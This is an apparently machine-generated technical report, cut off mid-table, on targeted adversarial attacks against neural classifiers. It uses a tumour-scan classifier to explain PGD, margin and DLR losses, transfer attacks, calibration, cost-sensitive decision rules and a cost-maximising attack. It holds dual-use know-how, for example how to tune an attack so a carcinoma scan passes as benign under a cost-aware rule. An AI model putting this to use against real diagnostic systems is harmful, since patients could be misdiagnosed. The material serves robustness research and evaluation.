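# Targeted adversarial attacks on neural classifiers and the role of model calibration

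## What the attacks, the costs and calibration are

A neural classifier is a trained network that sorts inputs, such as photographs or tissue scans, into a fixed set of classes. An adversarial attack makes a small change to an input, often too faint for a person to notice, that causes the classifier to mislabel it. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses which error the classifier makes. The usual measure of an attack is how many errors it causes, but some errors cost far more than others. An organisation that runs a classifier can account for this by combining the network's probabilities with a table of costs. An attacker can also aim for the costly errors. How well the organisation and the attacker do depends partly on calibration, which is how closely the network's probabilities match observed frequencies.

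This report uses a tumour classifier as its example throughout. Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019) used the same case to motivate their study, *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, because a doctor may care little which of several benign growths a scan shows, but very much if the classifier labels a malignant lobular carcinoma as a benign fibroadenoma. In the arithmetic below, calling a malignant tumour benign costs 10 units and calling a benign one malignant costs 1.

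### Logits and the softmax function

The last layer of a classifier with K classes outputs K numbers, one score z_k for each class. These raw scores are the logits. They can be negative, and they need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(k|x) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

Suppose the logits for a scan x are 3 for benign and 1 for malignant. Since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(1) about 2.7, the probabilities are 20.1/22.8 = 0.88 for benign and 0.12 for malignant. The network's confidence, meaning the probability of the class it predicts, is 0.88. The probabilities depend only on the gap between logits, because the ratio of two probabilities is exp(z_a − z_b), so logits of 103 and 101 would give the same confidence.

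Softmax guarantees only that the outputs are positive and sum to 1. We need data to check whether 12% of the scans with an output of 0.12 for "malignant" are actually malignant.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation set

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes an adversarial example as an input that stays close to the original by some measure of distance but changes the model's prediction. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it predicts the class the attacker chose. The two are the same when there are only two classes, because there is only one wrong answer. With more classes, an attack that makes a classifier mistake a carcinoma for another malignant tumour succeeds if it is untargeted, but fails if the attacker wanted the scan to pass as benign.

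According to NIST, researchers showed in 2004 that adversarial examples existed for the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, the teams of Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently found that gradient methods could produce such inputs for neural networks. Szegedy's team coined the term "adversarial examples".

Without a limit on the changes the task would be trivial, because an attacker could simply swap the scan for a different one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore attach to each input a set of allowed perturbations. The usual choice lets every pixel change by at most a fixed amount ε:

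Δ = {δ : |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i}

This set is called an ℓ∞ ball. The value of ε means little without the pixel scale. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, ε = 8 lets each pixel change by up to eight levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, ε = 0.004 is about one of those levels. The 2026 review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that perturbations of 0.004 can cut classification accuracy to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between types of error, so these figures don't show how many malignant tumours would be classified as benign.

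The pixel limit is a convention that describes many real attackers poorly. Hartnett and colleagues adopt it for mathematical convenience and concede that other researchers have criticised it as a basis for work on safety. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than running an optimisation. Results for a fixed ε are useful mainly because they are easy to compare, but they do not bound what a determined attacker could do by other means.

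Attacks also differ in what the attacker can access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target network, including its weights, and can compute exact gradients. This is a strong assumption, but NIST explains that it tests a system against the worst case. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example on one network, the surrogate, and submits it to another. Many papers, including the one by Hartnett and colleagues, classify transfer attacks as "black-box", a wider term that also covers attacks that query the target repeatedly.

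White-box attacks are usually stronger than transfer attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained networks to resist attack and tested them against both kinds. Under the strongest attacks they tried, accuracy was just over 89% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and about 46% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). Under transfer attacks, it stayed above 95% on MNIST and above 64% on CIFAR-10.

Transfer attacks can still do serious damage to networks without such training. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) computed one faint noise pattern (ε = 20) on a single pathology model and added it to tissue images for other models, whose weights they never used. On tumour images from The Cancer Genome Atlas, which they had not used to make the pattern, accuracy fell by 16.1 to 51.6 percentage points, depending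 on the model. Wang and colleagues warn that an attack could lead a model to misdiagnose a malignant tumour as benign, but their pattern does not test this threat because it does not target that error. It disrupts the features that the network extracts from the image, and the lost probability spreads over many wrong classes.

### Projected gradient descent

To find a harmful perturbation inside the set, the attacker first chooses an objective ℓ to maximise. An untargeted attack can use −log p(true class|x+δ), the cross-entropy loss that classifiers commonly minimise in training, so raising ℓ lowers the probability of the true class. A targeted attack can use log p(target|x+δ). Projected gradient descent (PGD) then raises ℓ in small steps, which is equivalent to descending −ℓ.

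For example, a pixel might have brightness 120, with a limit ε of 8 and a step size α of 2. The pixel may then take values from 112 to 128.

1. PGD starts from a random point in the perturbation set. Say this puts the pixel at 125.
2. It computes the gradient of ℓ with respect to the input, which gives for every pixel the direction in which a small change would raise ℓ. It keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by α in that direction. If the sign here is positive, the pixel goes to 127, and after another such step to 129.
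3. It projects the result back into the set. The value 129 is outside the permitted range, so the pixel returns to 128, the nearest value allowed.
4. It repeats the gradient step and the projection for a fixed number of rounds, often ten or more.

In one line, with Π for the projection, the update is

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ℓ(x(t))) ]

Taking the sign of the gradient suits this perturbation set because every pixel has the same allowance. For a small step, the objective rises fastest if each pixel changes by its full allowance in the direction that raises it, however small that pixel's gradient is. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε. Many small steps do better because the gradient changes along the way.

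PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation in the set, because ℓ has many separate peaks. To examine how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The peaks were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that attacks that use only gradients will not find much higher peaks, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist where gradient methods do not reach. The damage PGD causes is therefore a lower bound on the damage the perturbation set permits. When PGD fails, the network may be robust, or PGD may have missed a perturbation that works.

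### Costs and the two decision rules

A cost matrix C(A,B) gives the cost of predicting class A when the true class is B. For the tumour classifier it is

| | Truly malignant | Truly benign |
|---|---|---|
| Predict malignant | 0 | 1 |
| Predict benign | 10 | 0 |

Nobody knows the true class when the prediction is due, so the classifier's operator has to work with an average over the possibilities. The expected cost of predicting class A is

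C_A(x) = Σ_B C(A,B) p(B|x)

with the network's own probabilities as weights. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the rule that follows: predict the class with the lowest expected cost, even when another class is more probable. His illustration is a bank that reasonably refuses a large credit card payment although the payment is most likely legitimate. This is the minimum-cost rule. The more familiar maximum-probability rule ignores costs and predicts whichever class has the highest probability.

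The scan from before has probabilities of 0.88 for benign and 0.12 for malignant, so the maximum-probability rule predicts benign. Predicting benign has an expected cost of 10 × 0.12 = 1.2, while predicting malignant has an expected cost of 1 × 0.88 = 0.88, so the minimum-cost rule predicts malignant.

For two classes the minimum-cost rule reduces to a threshold. Let class 1 be malignant and class 2 benign, and let p be the probability of class 1. Correct predictions cost nothing, so predicting class 1 has expected cost C(1,2)(1 − p), and predicting class 2 has expected cost C(2,1)p. Class 1 is the cheaper prediction when

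C(1,2)(1 − p) < C(2,1)p

and solving for p gives p > p*, where

p* = C(1,2) / (C(1,2) + C(2,1))

With equal costs, p* is 0.5 and the two rules give the same label. With the costs above, p* is 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 0.09, so any scan with more than about a 9% probability of malignancy gets the malignant label.

Minimising expected cost can lower accuracy. If 12 of 100 scans like this one are malignant, the maximum-probability rule calls them all benign, makes 12 errors and incurs a cost of 120. The minimum-cost rule calls them all malignant and makes 88 errors, but incurs a cost of only 88. These totals are realised costs, which depend on the true classes, whereas the expected costs of 1.2 and 0.88 per scan are calculated from the network's probabilities. The realised and expected costs per scan agree here only because the example assumes that the proportion of malignant scans matches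 the network's predicted probability.

Elkan notes that multiplying every entry of the matrix by the same positive number changes no decision. For two classes with a zero diagonal, therefore, only the ratio of the costs matters. At 100 to 1 the threshold drops to about 1%, and at 1,000 to 1 to about 0.1%. Hartnett and colleagues point out that everyone agrees a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm, but it is hard to settle whether it is ten times worse or a thousand. A cancer is costly even when the diagnosis is right, but a matrix can always be shifted so that correct predictions cost zero. *Cost-sensitive Multi-class Classification from Probability Estimates* (O'Brien, Gupta and Gray, 2008) shows that subtracting a constant from a whole column (all the costs for one true class) leaves every decision unchanged.

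### Three classes and the probability simplex

A network with three classes outputs three probabilities that sum to 1, so each output is a point in a triangle called the probability simplex. Each corner represents certainty in one class, and the centre represents a probability of one third for each class. A decision rule divides the triangle into cells, one per predicted class. Under the maximum-probability rule, the three cells are equal in size and meet at the centre.

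Unequal costs move the boundaries. Hartnett and colleagues give an example that fits the tumour case well if classes 1 and 2 are two kinds of benign growth and class 3 is a carcinoma. Confusing the benign kinds costs 1, wrongly predicting carcinoma costs 3, and missing a carcinoma costs 10. The expected costs are then

C_1 = p_2 + 10p_3

C_2 = p_1 + 10p_3

C_3 = 3p_1 + 3p_2

For a scan with probabilities (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), the expected costs are 3.2, 3.5 and 2.1. The minimum-cost prediction is carcinoma, although the first benign class is much more probable. The cells now meet at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), where all three predictions have an expected cost of 2.4. The carcinoma cell has grown from a third of the triangle to eight thirteenths, about 62%.

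O'Brien and colleagues worked out this geometry in general. The boundary between two cells is where their expected costs are equal, and it is straight because both costs are linear in the probabilities. All the expected costs are equal at the equal-risk point, which lies outside the triangle for some matrices. Multiplying all the costs for one true class by a constant moves this point along the line through it and that class's corner. If missing a carcinoma costs 20 instead of 10, the point moves from (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to about (0.44, 0.44, 0.11), directly away from the carcinoma corner, and the carcinoma cell grows again. The boundary between the two benign classes still meets the edge opposite the carcinoma corner at its midpoint.

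An attacker who changes pixels moves the output across the triangle, and the position of the boundaries determines how far it has to move. Suppose only carcinoma and the first benign class have nonzero probability. To make the classifier miss a carcinoma, the attacker must push the carcinoma probability below 0.5 under the maximum-probability rule, but below 3/13, or 0.23, under the minimum-cost rule. The cost matrix therefore gives some protection against the dangerous error, a missed carcinoma, but it makes false alarms easier to cause, because the attacker only has to raise a benign scan's carcinoma probability to 0.23.

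### Calibration and how to measure it

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain calibration with a simple case: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be correct. In symbols, a network is perfectly calibrated if

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Calibration differs from accuracy. If 30% of tumours are malignant, a network that outputs "benign, 0.7" for every scan is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish malignant tumours from benign ones.

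No finite test set has enough predictions at every exact value of p, so the standard measure groups them. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights equal to each bin's share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m|/n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here is an invented test of the tumour classifier on 100 scans, with bins of width 0.1 and the empty bins left out.

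| Confidence bin | Scans | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.65 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.85 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.97 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.07 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.07 = 0.05. The classifier is overconfident, most of all in the highest-confidence bin. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. For a perfectly calibrated network, the plot follows the diagonal.

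ECE checks only the probability of the predicted class, which limits its use for cost-based decisions. In the three-class example, the network gave a benign class a probability of 0.5 and carcinoma 0.3. The decision depended on the 0.3, but ECE would check only the 0.5. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the result can also depend on the choice of bins.

Guo and colleagues found an ECE between 4% and 10% for most of the networks they tested. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, an early five-layer network had confidence close to its accuracy. A newer 110-layer network was more accurate but far too confident, with an ECE of 16.5%. Architectures have changed since 2017, but *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) still describes modern deep classifiers as highly accurate and often overconfident.

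### Temperature scaling

The most popular remedy divides all the logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before softmax:

p_T(k|x) = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature above 1 flattens them, and each approaches 1/K as T grows. A temperature below 1 sharpens them, and the top class's probability approaches 1 as T approaches 0. For the scan with logits 3 and 1, T = 2 changes the probabilities from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.73 and 0.27, while T = 0.5 changes them to 0.98 and 0.02.

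Benign stays the more probable class at every temperature because dividing by T can change the gaps between classes but not their order. After scaling, the ratio of any two probabilities is exp((z_a − z_b)/T), which for any positive T is above 1 exactly when z_a is larger than z_b. Predictions under the maximum-probability rule, and hence accuracy, therefore stay the same, but predictions under the minimum-cost rule can change, since a tumour probability of 0.02 is below the threshold of 0.09 and one of 0.12 is above it.

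The operator fits T on labelled data held back from training, keeping the network's weights fixed. Guo and colleagues choose the T that gives the true labels the highest likelihood, while Hartnett and colleagues choose the one with the lowest ECE. Fitting this single parameter cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Mattei and Loureiro show that the likelihood fit has a unique best temperature if the network gets at least one held-out example wrong. If it gets them all right, the fit drives T towards zero and the network's confidence in every prediction towards 100%, which is a hazard with a small collection of tumour scans. One safeguard is to rule out temperatures below 1.

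Some corrections are more flexible, such as matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a fitted matrix and adds a constant to each. It can change the predicted class, and it overfits badly with hundreds of classes, raising the ECE to 25.5% on the same 110-layer network. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits that never changes the predicted class.

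## Attacks that maximise the probability of a chosen class

### The objective and its gradient

The standard targeted attack picks one wrong class t and looks for the permitted perturbation that gives it the highest probability:

maximise log p(t|x+δ) over all δ in Δ

The objective log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the target class t, is usually called the cross-entropy objective because it equals minus the cross-entropy loss the network would have if t were the correct label. Taking the logarithm gives a simpler gradient and doesn't change which perturbation is best, since log p rises whenever p does.

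The upper limit of log p is 0, at the corner of the probability simplex where class t has probability 1. An attack can approach this corner but never reach it, because softmax outputs are always positive. Under the maximum-probability rule, the attack succeeds once t is more probable than every other class, which in a three-class problem can happen at a probability just above one third. The objective doesn't include this threshold, so PGD keeps moving towards the corner until it runs out of steps.

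To see what each step does, write the objective in terms of the logits:

log p_t = z_t − log[exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

The first term has a derivative of 1 with respect to z_t and 0 with respect to every other logit. The derivative of the log-sum with respect to any z_k is exp(z_k) divided by the whole sum, which is just p_k. Subtracting gives

∂ log p_t / ∂z_t = 1 − p_t

∂ log p_t / ∂z_k = −p_k, for every other class k

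and the chain rule carries this back to the pixels:

∇ log p_t = (1 − p_t) ∇z_t − Σ_{k≠t} p_k ∇z_k

The term with ∇z_t raises the target's logit with weight 1 − p_t, where p_t is the target's probability. The sum lowers the logit of every rival class, each with a weight equal to its current probability. These probabilities add up to 1 − p_t, so the total downward weight always equals the upward weight.

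A network might give a scan a probability of 0.7 for carcinoma, 0.2 for one kind of benign growth and 0.1 for another. If the attacker targets the first benign class, the weights are +0.8 on that class, −0.7 on carcinoma and −0.1 on the second benign class. Most of the downward push is on carcinoma, the main obstacle. An untargeted attack on the same scan would have weights of −0.3 on carcinoma, +0.2 on the first benign class and +0.1 on the second, so it tends to move the scan towards the most probable wrong class.

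All the weights in the targeted attack shrink as the target's probability approaches 1. This effect, called saturation, is one reason researchers have proposed objectives computed directly from the logits, without the softmax.

### Objectives built on the logits

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem around. They did not fix a limit ε and maximise the target's probability within it, but looked for the smallest perturbation that produces the target label:

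minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x+δ)

f(x+δ) = max( max_{k≠t} z_k − z_t , −κ )

Here ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared pixel changes, and c sets how much weight the attack gives to the label compared with the size of the change. A binary search finds the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. The function f is the margin loss. Its inner part is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, so f is positive while the target's logit is lower and reaches 0 when the two are equal. For the scan above, carcinoma's logit exceeds that of the first benign class by log(0.7/0.2) = 1.25, so f starts at 1.25.

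The constant κ sets how far the target's logit must exceed every other class's before the attack stops. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 in their main experiments, so their attacks stopped at the decision boundary. With a larger κ, the search continues until the target is at least exp(κ) times as probable as any other class. Until then, the gradient of the loss term has a constant size of 1 for the logits of the target and its strongest rival at that point, and is zero for the rest.

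Carlini and Wagner tested seven versions of f on 1,000 random cases from MNIST. With random targets and projected gradient descent, the margin loss succeeded every time, at an average distance of 3.41 (the square root of ‖δ‖², with pixel values from 0 to 1). Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but at an average distance of 4.11. When they computed the same margin from probabilities instead of logits, the attack succeeded in only 74% of cases, at an average distance of 15.06. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven, which is hard to reconcile with their success rates, because three other versions, all computed from probabilities, often failed.

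The simplest alternative is to maximise z_t alone. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) points out that the derivative of this target-logit loss with respect to z_t has a constant size of 1, so it cannot shrink during the attack. (The "logit calibration" in the title means rescaling logits inside the attack, not making probabilities match observed frequencies.) The drawback is that the loss ignores the other classes' logits. Adding 5 to every logit, for example, raises z_t by 5 but leaves every probability unchanged.

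In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) tracked the logits of 50 random adversarial examples on ResNet-50, a common image classifier. With cross-entropy loss, the target class's logit lead grew quickly in the first few steps and then stalled. With the target-logit loss, the lead kept growing, but the logits of rival classes also rose considerably.

The margin loss and the target-logit loss both depend on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed that dependence with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. They designed it for AutoAttack, their package of four attacks for testing defences. The targeted version, which the attack maximises, is

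DLR_t = (z_t − z_y) / [ z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2 ]

where y is the true class and z_(1), z_(3) and z_(4) are the largest, third largest and fourth largest logits. A constant added to every logit cancels within the numerator and within the denominator, and a positive factor cancels between them. Suppose the logits are 5 for the true class, 3 for the target, and 2 and 0 for two others. The DLR loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all four logits by ten leaves it at −0.5, while log p_t drops from −2.2 to −20.

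This formula needs at least four classes, so it would not work on a tumour classifier with three. It also compares the target only with the true class, so the DLR loss can be positive even when some other class has the highest logit and the network does not predict the target. This is a limitation for an attacker who needs one particular error, but not for AutoAttack, which counts any wrong prediction as a success and tries nine target classes only as different ways to cause one.

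### How the target is chosen

The success rate of a targeted attack is hard to interpret without knowing how the targets were chosen. Carlini and Wagner used three methods. In their "average case", they drew the target at random from the wrong classes. For the other two, they attacked every wrong class and reported the easiest one to reach as the "best case" and the hardest as the "worst case". For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they also targeted the least likely class.

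"Worst case" therefore describes how difficult the attack is, not how harmful. For a carcinoma scan, the hardest label to reach might be another malignant tumour, while a faint change to the image is enough to produce the dangerous benign label. A network could look very strong in Carlini and Wagner's worst case and still be easy to push into the most harmful error. Their experiments did not measure the worst-case cost, which is the highest realised cost that an attacker can cause within the perturbation set.

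Their results show how much the choice matters. The table gives the success rate of three attacks on 1,000 test images from each dataset. The number in brackets is the largest pixel change, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the successful attacks.

| Dataset and attack | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fast gradient sign | 100% (0.22) | 42% (0.26) | 0% |
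| MNIST, iterative gradient sign | 100% (0.14) | 100% (0.19) | 100% (0.26) |
| MNIST, Carlini and Wagner | 100% (0.13) | 100% (0.16) | 100% (0.23) |
| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign | 99% (0.015) | 51% (0.029) | 1% (0.34) |
| CIFAR-10, iterative gradient sign | 100% (0.0078) | 100% (0.014) | 100% (0.023) |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner | 100% (0.0092) | 100% (0.013) | 100% (0.019) |

On MNIST, the fast gradient sign method can look perfect, mediocre or useless, depending on how the target class is chosen. The iterative attacks reach every target, but only because Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful however large the change to the image was. Harder targets require larger changes. On CIFAR-10, their attack needed about twice the pixel change for the hardest target as for the easiest.

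Most later studies fix the perturbation limit ε in advance and measure how often attacks succeed within it, rather than how large a change they need. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 0.015 would be above the average change needed for a random target but below the average for the hardest target.

Carlini and Wagner found the same pattern on ImageNet in 2016. The fast gradient sign method made the Inception v3 network misclassify every image, but it produced a randomly chosen target class on 2% of images and the least likely class on none. Their own attack produced the least likely class on every image. The largest change it made to any pixel value in an image averaged 0.01, or about two and a half of the 255 brightness levels.

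### Results with access to the target network

White-box targeted attacks on ordinary networks now almost always succeed. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran plain PGD with the cross-entropy objective against a ResNet-50, using 500 ImageNet-style photographs that all the networks in their test classified correctly. PGD produced the target label on 99.4% of them at both ε = 4/255 and ε = 16/255.

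Dropping the pixel limit doesn't automatically make an attack stronger, since the image still has to look right. In *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack* (2025), Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues generated new pictures of the same object, such as one particular corgi in a different pose, and steered them towards a target class. They paired each of 26 objects with 30 random target classes, for a total of 780 attacks per method. Their method made a ResNet-50 predict the target class in 97.8% of attacks. DiffAttack, an earlier method that also uses an image generator, succeeded in 84.2%, and a method that only recolours the image succeeded in 1.2%.

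An attacker can also maximise log p_t without the weights if the system returns its full output. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026) did this in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* by sending altered images to a CIFAR-10 network and observing how the output changed. With ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image, four of their five set-ups reached the target class on every image. The average number of queries ranged from 494 to 1,833, depending on the search method. On ImageNet, where images have far more pixels to search over, the method that had needed the fewest queries on CIFAR-10 performed worst of those compared on targeted attacks.

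The choice of loss makes a visible difference on networks trained to resist attack, which are harder to fool. Croce and Hein compared untargeted versions of three losses on 43 such networks, using a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. On average, the networks still classified 54.0% of images correctly under attack with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with the DLR loss. The margin loss was less dependable than its average suggests, doing up to 21% worse than DLR on some networks and never more than 5% better. Testing with cross-entropy alone would have overestimated the networks' accuracy under attack by about five percentage points on average.

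Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, report results that separate the effect of the loss from that of targeting particular classes. On a robust CIFAR-100 network, accuracy under attack was 44.1% with untargeted cross-entropy and 39.6% with untargeted DLR. Targeted DLR attacks against several classes lowered it only slightly further, to 38.8%, and took nearly six times as long. They got almost the same result (38.9%) with no extra time by starting the untargeted attack with cross-entropy and then switching to DLR, after a few steps that pushed the image away from an unlikely class.

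These last two comparisons count every error alike. They show which loss is best at getting a robust network to make some mistake, but neither measures how often an attacker could get one specific wrong label, which is what matters for a carcinoma scan.

### Results on networks the attacker cannot access

Targeted attacks transfer poorly between networks. The PGD images that fooled Wang, Zheng and colleagues' ResNet-50 99.4% of the time did not produce the target label on any of three other networks. The best of the seven attacks they compared, an input-transformation method called OPS, had an average success rate of 11.7% at ε = 16/255 and 0.3% at ε = 4/255. Zhang and colleagues used a looser criterion, counting a transfer attack as successful if the target appeared among a network's top five predictions, but no method in their main comparison exceeded 11.5% on any other network.

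Some of this weakness may come from stopping the attacks too early. According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), researchers showed in 2021 that most studies had overestimated the difficulty of targeted transfer because they ran only a few iterations. With enough iterations, fairly simple attacks transferred well, and the target-logit loss improved them by a wide margin. Weng and colleagues' measurements suggest why: under that loss, the target class's lead keeps growing during a longer run, and a large lead on the surrogate allows for greater differences in another network's outputs. Wang, Zheng and colleagues list only ten steps for their attacks on classifiers, so the zero they report for PGD probably understates what an attacker could achieve with more steps.

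In the newest benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked 1,000 ImageNet-style images, each with a preset target label, using 300 steps at ε = 16/255. In the results below, the surrogate is always a ResNet-50, and the last column is the mean over the seven other networks without special defences.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Mean of seven others |
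|---|---|---|---|---|
| Po+Trip | 100.0% | 5.0% | 0.8% | 6.4% |
| Target-logit loss | 57.2% | 22.8% | 2.4% | 14.6% |
| Clean Feature Mixup | 99.1% | 54.2% | 21.6% | 47.6% |
| Everywhere | 99.8% | 64.2% | 23.0% | 54.0% |
| L2T | 100.0% | 80.5% | 41.5% | 77.6% |

Po+Trip replaces cross-entropy with a different measure of distance between the logits and the target label. Clean Feature Mixup blends the network's internal features for the attacked image with those of ordinary images. The Everywhere method attacks many regions of the image at once. L2T transforms the image before computing each gradient.

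The target-logit loss transfers better than Po+Trip but misses 43% of its targets on the surrogate itself, which is consistent with an objective that never lowers the logits of competing classes. Weng and colleagues' refinements did not improve on the plain version, averaging 14.5% across all the networks in the benchmark against 14.8%. Methods that vary the image or its internal features do far better than either.

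L2T, which was designed for untargeted attacks, beats Everywhere on all seven of the other undefended networks. This result fits poorly with part of the benchmark's own commentary, in which Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that input transformations designed for targeted attacks generally beat those designed for untargeted ones, and single out Everywhere as the best.

Wang, Ge and colleagues also found methods that failed to beat established baselines once everyone used the same settings, and they suspect that earlier studies made unfair comparisons. They warn against four habits:

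- Researchers compare attacks from different categories as if they were competitors, although an attacker could combine a better loss with a better image transformation.
- They test on old versions of standard networks. Newer weights for the ResNet family come from training with stronger data augmentation and are harder to fool.
- They evaluate attacks on images with fractional pixel values. A real attacker usually has to save the image as a file, which rounds every pixel. Carlini and Wagner had complained about this in 2016.
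- They leave out the computing cost, although many recent attacks calculate gradients for several copies of the image at every step.

The benchmark's overall averages include the surrogate, where success is easy, so Po+Trip (11.6%) looks close to the target-logit loss (14.8%). Without the surrogate, the figures are 4.3% and 11.2%. The entry for OPS also looks wrong. It lists a 45.2% success rate against an adversarially trained network (one trained on attacked images), where no other targeted attack exceeds 0.3%. The OPS figure is close to the benchmark's untargeted rates, so it may count any error as a success.

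Low transfer rates for targeted attacks on ImageNet are weak evidence that a hospital's classifier is safe, because hitting one chosen label out of 1,000 is much harder than hitting one out of two or three.

### Costs and the decision rule

None of these objectives includes a term for how harmful each error would be. An attacker can choose a harmful target, such as a benign label for a carcinoma scan, but must choose a single class. Suppose an attack on the first benign class has brought the probabilities to 0.40 for that class, 0.35 for the second benign class and 0.25 for carcinoma. The cross-entropy weights are then +0.60, −0.35 and −0.25. The attack puts more weight on lowering the second benign class than on lowering carcinoma, although either benign label would lead the doctor to miss the cancer.

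The success rates above also assume that the classifier predicts the most probable class. An attack that produces probabilities of 0.40 for the target benign class, 0.35 for the other benign class and 0.25 for carcinoma succeeds against such a classifier. The same attack fails if the operator uses the minimum-cost rule with the earlier three-class costs of 10, 3 and 1. The expected costs are then 2.85 and 2.90 for the two benign predictions and 2.25 for carcinoma, so the classifier still predicts carcinoma.

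Near the target's corner the two rules agree, because the expected cost of predicting a class that is almost certainly right is close to zero. An attack with a tight ε may never get that close. With two classes and the earlier cost ratio of 10 to 1, the attack has to make benign more than ten times as probable as malignant, which means a logit lead of more than log 10, or about 2.3. Carlini and Wagner's attack with κ = 0 would stop at an even split and fail. Setting κ slightly above 2.3 would fix this, but only for an attacker who knows the cost ratio. At 100 to 1 the lead has to exceed about 4.6, or 9.2 if the operator divides the logits by a temperature of 2 before applying the rule.

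## Attacks that raise or shift an expected cost

### The maxi-min objective

An attacker who cares about costs would ideally maximise the realised cost, but gradient methods cannot do this directly. With the three-class costs from before, a carcinoma scan costs the operator 0 while the classifier predicts carcinoma and 10 once it predicts either benign class. The cost jumps at the decision boundary and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The expected cost, by contrast, changes smoothly with the network's probabilities. Hartnett and colleagues use it as a substitute in their maxi-min attack:

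maximise min_A C_A(x+δ) over all δ in Δ

Here C_A(x+δ) is the expected cost of predicting class A for the altered scan. The formula takes the minimum over A because the operator can choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost. Raising the expected cost of predicting "benign" therefore achieves little if the expected cost of predicting "carcinoma" is still low.

The formula does not include the true class, so an attacker can run the attack without knowing the diagnosis. For the same reason, the attack pushes malignant and benign scans towards the same outputs. The attacker does need the operator's cost matrix. Hartnett and colleagues assume the attacker has it, and leave open whether an attacker could work it out by observing the classifier's predictions.

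To find the direction of each step, let A be the class that is currently cheapest to predict. Its expected cost is the sum of C(A,B)p_B over all classes B. Under softmax, raising z_k changes p_k at the rate p_k(1 − p_k) and every other p_B at the rate −p_B p_k. Adding up the effects gives

∂C_A/∂z_k = p_k · [C(A,k) − C_A]

A step therefore raises the logit of class k if the cost of mistaking k for A is higher than the current expected cost, and lowers it if that cost is lower. The logit of A always falls because C(A,A) is zero. The gradient depends only on the cost matrix row for the class with the lowest expected cost, so its direction changes abruptly when that class changes.

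### The three-class example

The table shows the gradient formula applied at three points of the earlier three-class example, in which confusing the two benign classes costs 1, a false alarm costs 3 and a missed carcinoma costs 10. Each cell lists the values for the first benign class, the second benign class and carcinoma, in that order.

| Probabilities | Expected costs | Cheapest prediction | Weights on the logits |
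|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.10, 0.70 | 7.1, 7.2, 0.9 | Carcinoma | +0.42, +0.21, −0.63 |
| 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.28, 1.1, 2.94 | First benign | −0.25, +0.06, +0.19 |
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 1.4, 1.5, 2.7 | First benign | −0.70, −0.16, +0.86 |

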